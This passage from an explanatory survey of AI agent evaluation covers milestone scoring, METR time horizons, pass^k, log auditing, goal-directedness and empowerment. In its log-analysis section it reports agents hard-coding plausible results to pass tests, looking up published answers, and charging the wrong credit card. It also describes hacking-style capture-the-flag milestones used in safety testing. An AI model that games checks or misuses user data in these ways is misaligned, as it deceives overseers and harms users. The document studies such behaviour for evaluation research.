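So the checkpoints within a task must tend to pass or fail together, or the tasks must differ greatly in difficulty. Either could produce roughly the right scores. In the chain below, the agent can pass a checkpoint only if it has passed all the earlier ones:

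| Assumption | Completion score | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Independent checkpoints, 94.4% each | 21% | 94% |
| Independent checkpoints, 54.8% each | Almost 0% | 55% |
| A chain of 27 checkpoints, each passed 94.4% of the time once reached | 21% | 49% |
| Independent checkpoints, but 24% of tasks are easy (99.5% each) and the rest hard (41% each) | 21% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |

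We can't tell from the two scores alone which explanation is right, and both probably contribute. Completion falls to zero on the longest tasks, which suggests unequal difficulty. *OSWORLD 2.0* also reports zero scores on 19% of tasks for GPT-5.5, 31% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 45% for MiniMax M3. With 27 independent checkpoints and roughly even odds of passing each, an agent would almost never score zero.

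One mistake can make an agent fail many checkpoints. If it misses the email that changes a budget, every figure that depends on the budget may be wrong. In KNOWS, the best agent, the Comet browser, failed 124 checks of how its documents and slides were organised, and 84 of those failures came from one original task, where it left out the requested slide structure.

A benchmark with 108 tasks and about 2,900 checkpoints doesn't provide 2,900 independent pieces of evidence, so any estimate of a partial score's error should use the task as the unit, as Rupawalla's does.

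The scores also show how far the agent gets when it fails. Completed tasks contribute 20.6 points of Opus 4.8's 54.8%, so it averages 43% (34.2/79.4) on the tasks it doesn't finish. A later agent, from *Qwen-CUA* (2026), has similar results. It completes 21.2% of tasks and scores 53.3% overall, so it averages 41% on unfinished tasks.

### Milestones in safety evaluations

Milestones are particularly useful in tests for dangerous capabilities because they can show an agent getting closer to a capability before it fully has it. If testers count only complete cyberattacks, for example, an agent's score stays at zero until it can carry one out. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind used milestones in some of their 2024 tests.

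A newer example is DeepRed, from *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of ten "capture the flag" challenges in which the agent has to break into a practice computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The checkpoints come from published solutions and include identifying a service that the computer runs, recovering a password, gaining access and then obtaining administrator rights. One language model summarises the log of each run, and a judge model marks which checkpoints the agent reached.

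In preliminary tests, no agent fully solved any of the ten challenges, so every agent's completion score would have been zero. In the main study, the best of ten models reached 35% of the checkpoints on average. Al-Kaswan and colleagues excluded models above a certain price, so 35% isn't an estimate of what the strongest models could do.

You also can't tell from a score of 35% how close an agent is to succeeding. Suppose a challenge has ten steps that must happen in order, and an agent has an 80% chance of completing each step it reaches. On average it completes 36% of the steps, and it solves the whole challenge 11% of the time. An agent that always completes the first three or four steps but never the next one would have about the same average, yet it would never solve the challenge. For safety purposes, it would help to report both the average and the milestone the agent fails to reach.

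The best run may also matter more than the average, because an attacker can try repeatedly. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* defines a suitable measure, although for ordinary assistants rather than attackers. It takes the highest progress an agent makes in k attempts at each task and averages that over tasks.

### Objections and repairs

One complaint about milestones is that they assume a particular route to the solution. DeepRed's checkpoints follow a single solution path, so an agent that takes another path could miss several of them. OSWorld 2.0 avoids much of this problem by checking only the final state. Another remedy is to restore credit afterwards. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) accepts checkpoints in any order, and if the final spreadsheet is right, it also credits the agent for reading the inputs, even if the log has no record of it. Xu and colleagues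 similarly give full credit when a correct result was marked as a failure only because the grader misjudged an intermediate step. Restoring credit this way may reward an agent that guessed the answer for work it never did.

Final-state checks also account for progress that an agent later destroys. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, asked agents to extend a program in stages and reran the checks for earlier requirements each time. Of the previously met requirements that they rechecked, 11.4% later failed. AgentBoard's formula would still give credit for these because it records the best state so far. That credit may help a developer study where an agent goes wrong, but it doesn't reflect the broken program that the user receives.

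Easy milestones can inflate the score. On AgentBoard's simulated shopping site, Llama2-13b had a progress rate of 63.5% but completed only 10.8% of the tasks. GPT-4 completed 39.0%, but its progress rate was only 13 points higher than Llama2-13b's. In KNOWS, Comet made a slide deck that scored 0.54 on ACF and 0.59 on SF, although Gill and colleagues considered it practically unusable. The stricter ASC score of 0.14 fits the deck's quality better.

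Mandatory criteria can stop an agent from earning easy credit for a useless result. In Bank-World, they guarantee that an agent that does nothing scores zero on 45 of the 50 tasks. On the other five, they only rule out a full score. On one of these, an idle agent could score as high as 0.9 if the judge passed everything left to its discretion. Prerequisites like WebArena-Pro's can have a similar effect. But the more criteria a designer makes mandatory, the closer the score gets to pass or fail.

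The weights are harder to defend, because there is no obvious reason why building a program should be worth three times as much as downloading its code, rather than twice or ten times. Xu and colleagues had someone who hadn't written the tasks check that the points were consistent, which should remove the oddest choices but doesn't make the rest correct. Recalculating the ranking under several reasonable weightings is a sensible precaution. If two agents change places, as GPT-5.5 and Claude did on KNOWS, the partial score is poor evidence that either is better.

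### Checklists written by a language model

Milestones also take a lot of work to write. Each KNOWS task took about 9 to 18 hours of expert time, including its grader. Qin, Yin and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories*, tried to automate the job for benchmarks that already have a pass-or-fail grader. Their method works like this:

1. People write general rules for what makes a good checklist item. They do this once, not for every task.
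2. A language model reads a task's instruction and its existing grader, then writes a checklist. It sees no agent's run and no reference solution, so it can't tailor the list to either.
3. A program rejects any item that doesn't quote the instruction word for word, or that refers to a test that doesn't exist.
4. A different model reads the log of a run and marks each item "yes", "no" or "abstain". It abstains if the log doesn't contain enough evidence.
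5. The score is the number of "yes" answers divided by the number of "yes" and "no" answers together.

An optional last step adds the original grader's verdict as one more item, so that a failed run can't get a perfect score. If the log supports all nine items on a list but the grader rejects the saved file, the score becomes 9/10 instead of 9/9.

The model wrote 713 checklist items for 87 tasks. Qin and colleagues tested the scores, without the optional step, by measuring how often a run that passed the official grader outranked one that failed. This happened 68.9% of the time, compared with 61.9% when a model gave the whole run a single score. Random scores would achieve 50%, so the improvement is modest. A perfect result wouldn't be the right target, since partial credit is supposed to add something that the pass-or-fail verdict leaves out. Agreement with people is a more direct test.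 On 96 runs from 12 tasks, the checklists agreed with people more than whole-run scoring did.

Qin and colleagues then compared 1,946 pairs of runs in which an agent worked with and without a "skill", a set of written instructions for a type of task. In 879 pairs, the skill made no difference to whether the agent passed, but the checklist score often changed by more than 0.10, rising in 20.9% of those pairs and falling in 18.7%. Some of these changes may be noise from the judge or ordinary variation between runs, but none of them would show up in a completion score.

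The score leaves out items on which the judge abstains, so a run with three "yes" marks and six abstentions scores 3/3, or 100%, the same as a run that demonstrably met all nine requirements. Qin and colleagues therefore report separately how much of the checklist the judge could decide. The checklist also depends on the original instruction and grader, so an unreasonable requirement in the grader may carry over to the new items.

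## What goal-based scores leave unmeasured, and the replies

Many of the problems so far come from grading. Correct patches fail, guesses pass, and nobody can say how many points a milestone deserves. A perfect grader would fix these problems, but its scores would still cover only a fixed set of goals and leave out whatever else the agent did or could have done. Evaluators can address much of this while still using goals. Any alternative to goal-based scores therefore has to be compared with these improved versions as well as with a plain success rate.

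### From chosen tasks to general ability

The owner of the lamp shop wants to know how an agent will handle next month's work, which won't consist of benchmark tasks. Benchmarks also cover some kinds of work much better than others. *A benchmark map of the US economy*, by Mercor, a company that sells data to AI developers, matches 29 benchmarks to 923 occupations. Only 208 of these occupations have a task that at least five benchmark prompts cover. The 208 include 29 of the 36 computing and mathematics occupations, but just 12 of the 89 healthcare practitioner occupations.

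One reply is to pool many tasks and report the result on a scale that means something outside the benchmark. The best-known example is METR's *time horizon*. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, including a three-second question about which of four files is a shell script and an eight-hour project to speed up a trading simulator. They timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and took the geometric mean of the successful attempts as a task's length. Agents then attempted each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted this curve to each agent's results:

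p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the agent's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. The fit gives each agent a time horizon, h, and a slope, β, which controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so an agent with a two-hour time horizon has a 50% chance on tasks that take a person two hours. If its β is 0.86, it has an 80% chance on 24-minute tasks and a 20% chance on 10-hour tasks. The time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they can complete.

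Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon of the best models rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, doubling about every seven months. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update from November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the more recent doubling time at about 3.6 months, or a tenfold increase per year. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

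The trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on LessWrong, varied the treatment of the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But counting the failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3. Kwa and colleagues also found that, on some of METR's own software tasks, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. A 27-hour horizon therefore refers to work that takes a capable newcomer 27 hours, but that someone who knows the project might do in an afternoon.

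It's less clear that the time horizon measures general ability, because METR's tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other areas, including self-driving and computer use. Horizons grew exponentially in those areas too, but from very different starting levels, and METR expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

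The method doesn't work at all in some areas. The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects in fields such as architecture and video, records how long each project took the professional who did it. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, agents are no less successful on the longer projects. Transcribing music may be quick for a trained person but beyond current models, while a model can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. If success doesn't fall as projects get longer, the point where it crosses 50% has no useful meaning.

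Tasks with checkable answers may also make models look more capable than they are. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, notes that METR's update included some tasks that call for judgment, and that models did worse than people on one of them, which was scoring philosophical arguments. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the commentator Ramez Naam compares horizons at 80% success with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI, and finds the benchmark-based horizons 33 and 41 times longer. These horizons were extrapolated from another index rather than taken from METR's own measurements, so some of the gap may come from the conversion.

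Human time is only a stand-in for difficulty, and another approach is to estimate difficulty from the agents' results. A Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing, gives each agent j a single ability α_j and each task i a single difficulty θ_i, and assumes that

log(p/(1 − p)) = α_j − βθ_i

A task gets a high difficulty rating if even strong agents tend to fail it, and an agent gets a high ability rating if it solves difficult tasks. Evaluators can then compare agents that attempted different sets of tasks, as long as the sets overlap enough.

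Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted an extended version of this model to METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. A rise in time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller improvement than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. When they rescaled the estimated abilities to fit METR's chart, they got almost the same points METR had plotted. So METR's curve may be a good record of ability at software tasks even where the minutes on its axis are misleading.

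The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same family of models to combine many benchmarks into one number. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 tied at 166 in October, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which shared first place. The index can include benchmarks that have no human times, but the lamp shop can't tell from a score of 166 what work the model could do.

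A single score also can't show that an agent is strong in one respect and weak in another. *Measurement layouts* estimate several abilities at once. Researchers label each task with its demands, such as how much the agent must remember or how many steps it must plan, then look for the set of abilities that best explains the agent's successes and failures. If an agent reliably corrects an address shown on the order page but fails when the address is in the third of forty messages, the layout would attribute the failures to memory, not to editing orders, and would predict trouble on other tasks that demand a lot of memory. This is more useful to a buyer than a single score, but the predictions depend on accurate labels, and the layout can't estimate an ability that none of the tasks require.

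### Floors and ceilings

A task doesn't help to rank agents if they all fail it or all succeed. In the Rasch model, the information that one attempt gives about an agent's ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the agent's chance of success. This is largest, at 0.25, when the agent has an even chance. At a success rate of 2.5% or 97.5% it is 0.024, so evaluators would need about ten times as many attempts for the same precision.

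The obvious reply is to write harder tasks when agents score near the maximum, and easier tasks or milestones when they score at the minimum. The Remote Labor Index began as a very hard test. It has 240 projects that took humans a median of 11.5 hours, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet. For each project, the agent gets a real client's brief and files. Human evaluators compare its work with what a paid professional delivered, and the score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good.

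The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. The table shows some later results. The last column gives the contribution of each attempt as a share of its maximum, on the simplifying assumption that all projects are equally hard:

| Agent | Score | Projects (of 240) | Information per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best at launch | 2.5% | 6 | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 | 16% |
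| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 | 31% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 | 97% |

The first five rows come from the Center for AI Safety, and Anthropic published the last in November 2026. Among the early agents, GPT-5.2 (2.5%) had only three more accepted projects than Gemini 3 Pro (1.25%), so chance could easily have reversed their order. Thirteen months after the launch, the index is in the range where it separates agents best, but at this rate it won't stay there for long.

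Some of the rise comes from better support for the models. For the three newest models in its update, the Center for AI Safety added a second agent that reviews the work as a demanding client would and sends it back for improvement. It also allowed Claude Fable 5 up to $150 per project, and the others $50, because Claude Fable 5 costs more to run.

METR had the opposite problem, a ceiling. In February 2026 it estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, advises against taking the figure literally, since its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The agent solved most of the tasks, and there were too few long ones to show where it would start to fail. METR had already added tasks in January, which reduced the upper limit of the confidence interval for the previous model, Claude Opus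 4.5, from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. By May it was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. The November update then added harder tasks.

Longer tasks are expensive to prepare. METR (2026) timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. Nguyen and Fithian add that the relation between human time and difficulty could differ for longer tasks. There might be another flat stretch like the one between 2 and 30 minutes, and nobody can tell until agents have attempted the tasks.

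Harder work is also harder to grade. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it to match human verdicts on older models. Its scores for newer models were much too high. It gave GPT-5.5 17.9%, while people gave it 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered a convincing picture of a redesigned bathroom that it had made with an image generator, but the 3D model behind the picture was supposed to be the source, and it was crude and untextured. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D file and inspect it, which takes much the same skill as the project itself. The judge ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, so it may still be useful for comparing them.

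### What an agent does besides the task

Suppose two agents in the lamp shop fail to correct Dana Reyes's address. One reports that it couldn't find the order, and the other sends her address to a different customer. A perfect grader gives both zero, because neither did what the shop asked. Kapoor and colleagues make the same point about web benchmarks, which give the same score to an agent that declines to answer and one that leaks the user's credit card details.

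Kapoor and colleagues reply by examining the logs of agents' runs. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard ran 9 models on 9 benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service, making 21,730 runs at a cost of about $40,000. All the runs used the same evaluation software, which recorded every call to the models. There were too many logs to read by hand, so the researchers used Docent, a tool in which language models search logs for behaviour that a person has described. The main analysis covered 1,634 runs from three benchmarks and looked for six things: broken instructions, failed uses of tools, recovery from errors, attempts to check the work, obstacles in the environment, and shortcuts. The researchers then read a sample of the flagged logs to check whether the tool was right.

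They found behaviour that the scores had hidden:

- Some agents had passed tests on CORE-Bench and SciCode, two science benchmarks, by writing plausible results directly into their code instead of computing them.
- The lookups of published answers mentioned earlier accounted for eight cases on AssistantBench, a benchmark of web research.
- Agents booking flights sometimes charged the wrong credit card.
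- On AssistantBench and CORE-Bench, the final answer broke an explicit instruction in more than 60% of the failed tasks.
- In roughly 40% of the failed tasks, the agent had run into an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file.

A broken instruction and a crashed browser need different fixes, so telling them apart is useful even to someone who cares only about the completion score. Agents that checked their work were also 13% to 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. This doesn't prove that checking helped, because agents may check only when the task is going well.

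Reading the logs can also change the scores. Kapoor and colleagues found that a scaffold for the customer-service benchmark τ-bench included examples from the test itself. The scaffold came from the benchmark's official files, and they had to discard runs they had already paid for. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR uses language models and keywords to search every set of runs for cheating, and human reviewers decide which runs to rescore.

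The models in Kapoor and colleagues' study date from 2025, so current agents may misbehave more or less often. The method's more lasting limit is that somebody has to describe a behaviour before Docent can search for it. If an agent did something harmful that fits none of the six categories, the search could miss it, as the grader did, because nobody had described it in advance. Still, describing a type of behaviour is much less work than writing a check for it in every task, and researchers who later think of a new type can search old logs for it, which they couldn't do with only a table of scores.

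### Inability and lack of effort

An agent may fail because it can't do a task, or because it doesn't use abilities it has. A better prompt or scaffold might fix the second problem but probably not the first. Kwa and colleagues sorted 32 failed runs by OpenAI's o1 and found that the model had given up too early in 16 of them. GPT-5.5 likewise stopped with important work undone in most of its runs on OSWorld 2.0. But giving up early could itself come from an inability to recognise that the work is incomplete.

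Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define *goal-directedness* as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it like this:

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

Each result is an average over many attempts. A score of 1 means the model does as well as its abilities allow, and 0 means it does no better than chance. A model with poor abilities can still score 1 if it makes full use of them.

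The hard part is to find out what full use of a model's abilities would achieve. Everitt and colleagues chose tasks that they could split into parts and tested each part separately. In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high. The model can measure them, but each measurement has a random error of about 10%, so it should measure every block several times. The procedure has four steps:

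1. The model does the whole task, and the researchers record the height of its tower.
2. In a separate test, the model only has to estimate the height of one block. The researchers record its errors.
3. A simulation adds errors of this size to the true heights of the blocks and picks the two that seem tallest. Repeated 10,000 times, this shows how tall the towers would be if the model measured as carefully as it did in the separate test.
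4. The simulation also picks two blocks at random, to give the random result.

For example, if random towers average 15 cm, simulated towers 17.2 cm and the model's towers 16.1 cm, goal-directedness is (16.1 − 15)/(17.2 − 15), or 0.5. The model has achieved half of the improvement over chance that its measuring ability would allow.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, using three to five blocks. In other tasks, the models had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, in some cases despite random disturbances. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements,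 and continued without doing so.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the measure reflects something about the models and not just the tasks. This order also differed from their ranking by performance. GPT-4o could build a specified arrangement almost perfectly when that was its only task, but did no better than the other models when it also had to plan the arrangement. Adding "really go for it" to the prompt improved Gemini 2.0 Flash's results, but it still performed below its abilities.

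This shows a lack of effort only if two assumptions hold. The first is that the model knows how to combine the parts. If it doesn't, a low score could reflect poor planning, which is another inability. Everitt and colleagues read the logs and found that the models nearly always had the right approach, although on some tasks they needed a hint that their first idea might not be the best. The second assumption is that models make full use of their abilities on the short tests. A model that is careless there too will seem less able and more goal-directed than it is.

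The experiments used small puzzles and models without scaffolds. Everitt and colleagues also tried reasoning models, but those models often invented the environment's replies, so the results are weak evidence about the agents of late 2026. The method would be hard to apply to an expense claim or a software project, where nobody can easily test each part separately and predict the result of combining them. The Center for AI Safety's second agent is a cruder alternative. If a model's work improves when a reviewer keeps sending it back, the first attempt didn't show everything the model could do. This gives a better estimate of what the model can achieve, though it doesn't explain the shortfall.

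### One success and repeated successes

The difference between succeeding once and succeeding every time, which matters so much to the lamp shop, has two standard measures. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all k succeed. If every attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

For p = 70%, the two measures separate quickly:

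| Attempts (k) | pass@k | pass^k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 91% | 49% |
| 3 | 97.3% | 34.3% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 16.8% |
| 8 | 99.99% | 5.8% |

Evaluators don't know p, so they run each task n times and count the successes, c. They then work out what share of all possible groups of k runs contains at least one success, or only successes. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b runs from a, this gives

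pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k)/C(n, k)

With 7 successes in 10 runs, pass@3 is 1 − 1/120, or 99.2%, and pass^3 is 35/120, or 29.2%. Cubing the observed 70% success rate would give 34.3%, but this method overestimates pass^3 on average, because a lucky set of runs raises the cube by more than an equally unlucky set lowers it.

Doing this for each task and then averaging is important because agents with the same overall success rate can behave very differently. Suppose one agent has a 70% chance of completing each of ten tasks, while another always completes seven of them and never completes the other three. Both score 70%. The first has a pass^3 of 34.3%, while the second has a pass@3 and a pass^3 of 70%, because repeating a task never changes its result. The second agent is much easier to work with, since the shop can find out which seven jobs it does well and give it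 only those.

Real agents seem to be somewhere between the two. METR describes a GPT-5 agent with a time horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its success rate on the mixed third was 50%, its pass^3 for the whole group would be 37.5%, three times the 12.5% expected if it had a 50% chance of success on every task. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across METR's data. In 83% of cases, an agent's repeated runs on a task either all succeeded or all failed. This would have happened in about 60% of cases if only the agent's ability and how long the task takes people mattered.

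Time horizons can also be measured at success rates above 50%. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than at 50%. For the agent with a two-hour horizon and a β of 0.86, the curve gives a 99% horizon of about 35 seconds. METR doesn't publish horizons at such high success rates because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

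Repeated runs are a poor way to find rare failures. An agent that completes a task 20 times in a row could still fail up to 14% of the time, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that it fails less than 1% of the time, evaluators would need about 300 successes in a row. That may be affordable for a task like changing an address, but not for an OSWorld 2.0 task that costs $72 per run.

### Who chooses the goals

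Better statistics can extract more information from a set of tasks, but someone still has to decide which tasks belong in the set. METR found that the growth rate of time horizons was somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks, even though the tasks were all of a similar kind. Evaluators with different ideas about which work matters would have produced a different curve.

Evaluators can choose goals that are closer to real work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) turned 11 jobs from their own research group, such as designing graphics and planning projects, into tests, and graded the results by the standards they apply to their colleagues. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met about 65% of the criteria on average. This is good evidence about whether AI can do Epoch's work, but the evaluation took more effort than most benchmarks, and a hospital or a shop would have to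 write its own tests.

Language models can't yet fully take over the job of designing evaluations. They can write instructions and checklists, but Newsroom America reports that when models had to design new evaluations for METR's November update, METR's researchers considered none of them useful. The researchers' standards may be unusually strict, and models could improve at this as quickly as they have at other tasks.

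Having to choose a goal is hardly a drawback for a buyer who already knows what job the agent should do. It is more of a problem for someone looking for abilities that nobody has thought to test, which is the case empowerment is meant for.

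## Empowerment: measuring an agent's influence on future states

Empowerment was developed with animals and robots in mind, before language-model agents existed. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, pointed out that sugar near a bacterium, social status in a chimpanzee and money in a person's bank account all give their owner more options, and they wanted a single measure that would cover all three. They used information theory, the mathematics of sending messages, to measure how much information an agent's actions could carry into what it senses later. Counting the available actions isn't enough, because two actions may have the same result, and one action may have different results on different occasions.

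### Entropy and mutual information

Suppose the lamp shop's staff website has a menu with four links: Orders, Customers, Stock and Reports. Each opens its own page. Before the agent clicks, an observer doesn't know which link it will choose. *Entropy* measures this uncertainty in bits:

H(A) = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + p₃ log₂ p₃ + p₄ log₂ p₄)

Here A is the click and p₁ to p₄ are the probabilities of the four links. If the agent chooses each link equally often, the entropy is 2 bits, the number of yes-or-no questions the observer would need to identify the link. If the agent always chooses Orders, the entropy is 0. If it chooses Orders 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time, the entropy is 0.24 bits.

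Now the observer sees the page that appears after the click, S, but not the click itself. The uncertainty about the click that remains, on average, is the *conditional entropy*, H(A | S). *Mutual information* is the amount by which seeing the page reduced the uncertainty:

I(A; S) = H(A) − H(A | S)

For the menu, this gives:

| The agent's choices | The links | H(A) | H(A \| S) | I(A; S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
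| Each page equally often | All work | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Each page equally often | Half the clicks fail at random | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Always Orders | All work | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

In the second row, a failed click leaves the menu on the screen, so the observer learns nothing about which link the agent tried. Clicks fail half the time, so on average 1 of the 2 bits remains. The third row is like the earlier case of the agent that always opened order 1047. The result is 0 bits even if Orders is the page the agent needs.

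### Empowerment and effective empowerment

Klyubin and colleagues define empowerment as the largest mutual information that any way of choosing actions could produce:

empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

Information theorists call this maximum the *channel capacity*. It is 2 bits when there are four working links, even for an agent that always clicks Orders, because the agent could have clicked each link equally often. A can also stand for a sequence of n actions, and S for what the agent senses at the end.

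Salge, Glackin and Polani's introduction to the subject, *Empowerment* (2013), shows that when nothing is random, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can reach. For example, if Stock and Reports opened the same page, the menu's four links would lead to three pages, and the agent's empowerment would be log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. Clicking all four links equally often would give only 1.5 bits, because the shared page would come up twice as often as each of the others. The agent would reach 1.58 bits by clicking Stock and Reports half as often as the other two links.

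This describes the agent's situation well but is a poor test of the agent, because a language model that can't read the menu has the same 2 bits of empowerment as one that can.

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, use a different version, which they call *effective empowerment*. They were designing AI assistants that help people by making the people's own actions more influential. They had recordings of what people did, not of everything they could have done, so they measured the information carried by the actions people actually took. Song and colleagues apply the same idea to language-model agents:

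E(π) = the average of log₂ [ P(s\* | s_t, a_t) / P(s\* | s_t) ]

The symbols have these meanings:

- π is the agent's *policy*, the probabilities with which it chooses each action in each state.
- s_t is the state at step t, and a_t is the action the agent takes there.
- s\* is a later state from the same run, k steps ahead. A random draw decides k, which takes the values 0, 1, 2 and so on with probability (1 − γ)γᵏ.
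- γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far ahead the measure tends to look.
- P(s\* | s_t, a_t) is the probability of the later state given the current state and the action. P(s\* | s_t) is its probability given the current state alone.

The average covers the states the agent visits, the actions it takes there and the states that follow. With a one-step horizon in the menu example, clicking a working link raises the probability of its page from 1/4 to 1, a fourfold increase, or log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

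The random draw is useful because actions can take time to have an effect. For example, a corrected address may not show until the agent reopens the order several pages later. With γ at 0.9, the sampled state is nine steps ahead on average. About half the draws are within six steps, and 12% are at least 20 steps ahead. A draw of k = 0 picks the current state, which the action can't change.

Myers and colleagues add up the information over a run, giving less weight to later steps, while Song and colleagues average it. Song and colleagues also define the measure over the underlying state, whereas Klyubin and colleagues count only effects the agent can sense. If an agent changes a database record that no page displays, only Song and colleagues' definition includes the change. In practice, though, they have to estimate the measure from the text the agent sees.

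### The entropy limit

Conditional entropy can't be negative, because an observer can't be less than completely certain. From the definition of mutual information, it follows that in any given state

I(A; S) = H(A) − H(A | S) ≤ H(A)

An agent's action can't carry more information about the future than the observer's initial uncertainty about that action. This limit holds for any environment and any number of steps ahead. If the agent chooses Orders 97% of the time in a state, its score there is at most 0.24 bits, however much depends on opening the right page.

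An agent that always does the same thing has empowerment close to zero. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) apply this property to coding in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. When a programmer writes boilerplate (routine code that anyone could predict), the programmer's empowerment is low even though the code is correct. They therefore trained a coding assistant to fill in the predictable text and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred it to a strong alternative 78% of the time.

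The same property is a problem when evaluating an agent, so it matters that Song and colleagues gave their agents varied goals. If each of the four pages is the goal in a quarter of the runs, an agent that always opens the right page will click each link equally often, and its click will carry 2 bits of information.

### What varied goals make the score measure

Varying the goals isn't enough to separate good agents from bad ones. Suppose the menu stays visible on every page and the agent makes ten clicks per run. The table compares four invented agents. At every click, the mostly right agent has a 70% chance of choosing the goal page, and otherwise picks one of the other three pages at random.

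| Agent | Clicks on the goal page | Information in the first click about the next page | Information in the first click about the page after the tenth click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100% | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Mostly right | 70% | 2 bits | 0.24 bits |
| Random | 25% | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Always Orders | 25% | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The random agent scores as well as the perfect one when empowerment is measured one step ahead. The ranking of agents is much more sensible at ten steps, because later clicks have overwritten the first one by then. The first click then helps an observer predict the final page only if the same goal guided it and the later clicks.

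This is a reason to look far ahead, but it also shows that "influence" is a loose description of what the score measures. If someone forced the always-right agent to make a different first click, it would still finish on its goal page, so the first click predicts the final page without causing it. Klyubin and colleagues point out that mutual information is symmetric and doesn't measure causation, unlike channel capacity, which assumes that the agent can choose its actions freely. Salge and colleagues add that observed data are enough to compute empowerment only if nothing else causes both the action and the outcome. When goals vary, the goal causes both. A high effective empowerment may therefore come from real influence, consistent pursuit of a goal, or both.

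Which agent scores higher can also depend on γ. Once the always-right agent is on its goal page, its next click is predictable and carries no information. If we look only one step ahead and average over all ten clicks, the always-right agent scores 0.2 bits and the random agent scores 2 bits.

The measure is goal-agnostic in the sense that its formula contains no goals, but the data depend on them. If 70% of the runs called for Orders and 10% for each of the other pages, the first click of the always-right agent would carry 1.36 bits instead of 2, although the agent hadn't changed. Scores are therefore comparable only between agents that worked in the same environment on the same mix of goals. The text that represents the current state must also leave out the goal. If an observer can read "find order 1047" there, they can predict what a good agent will click, and the agent's score falls towards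 zero.

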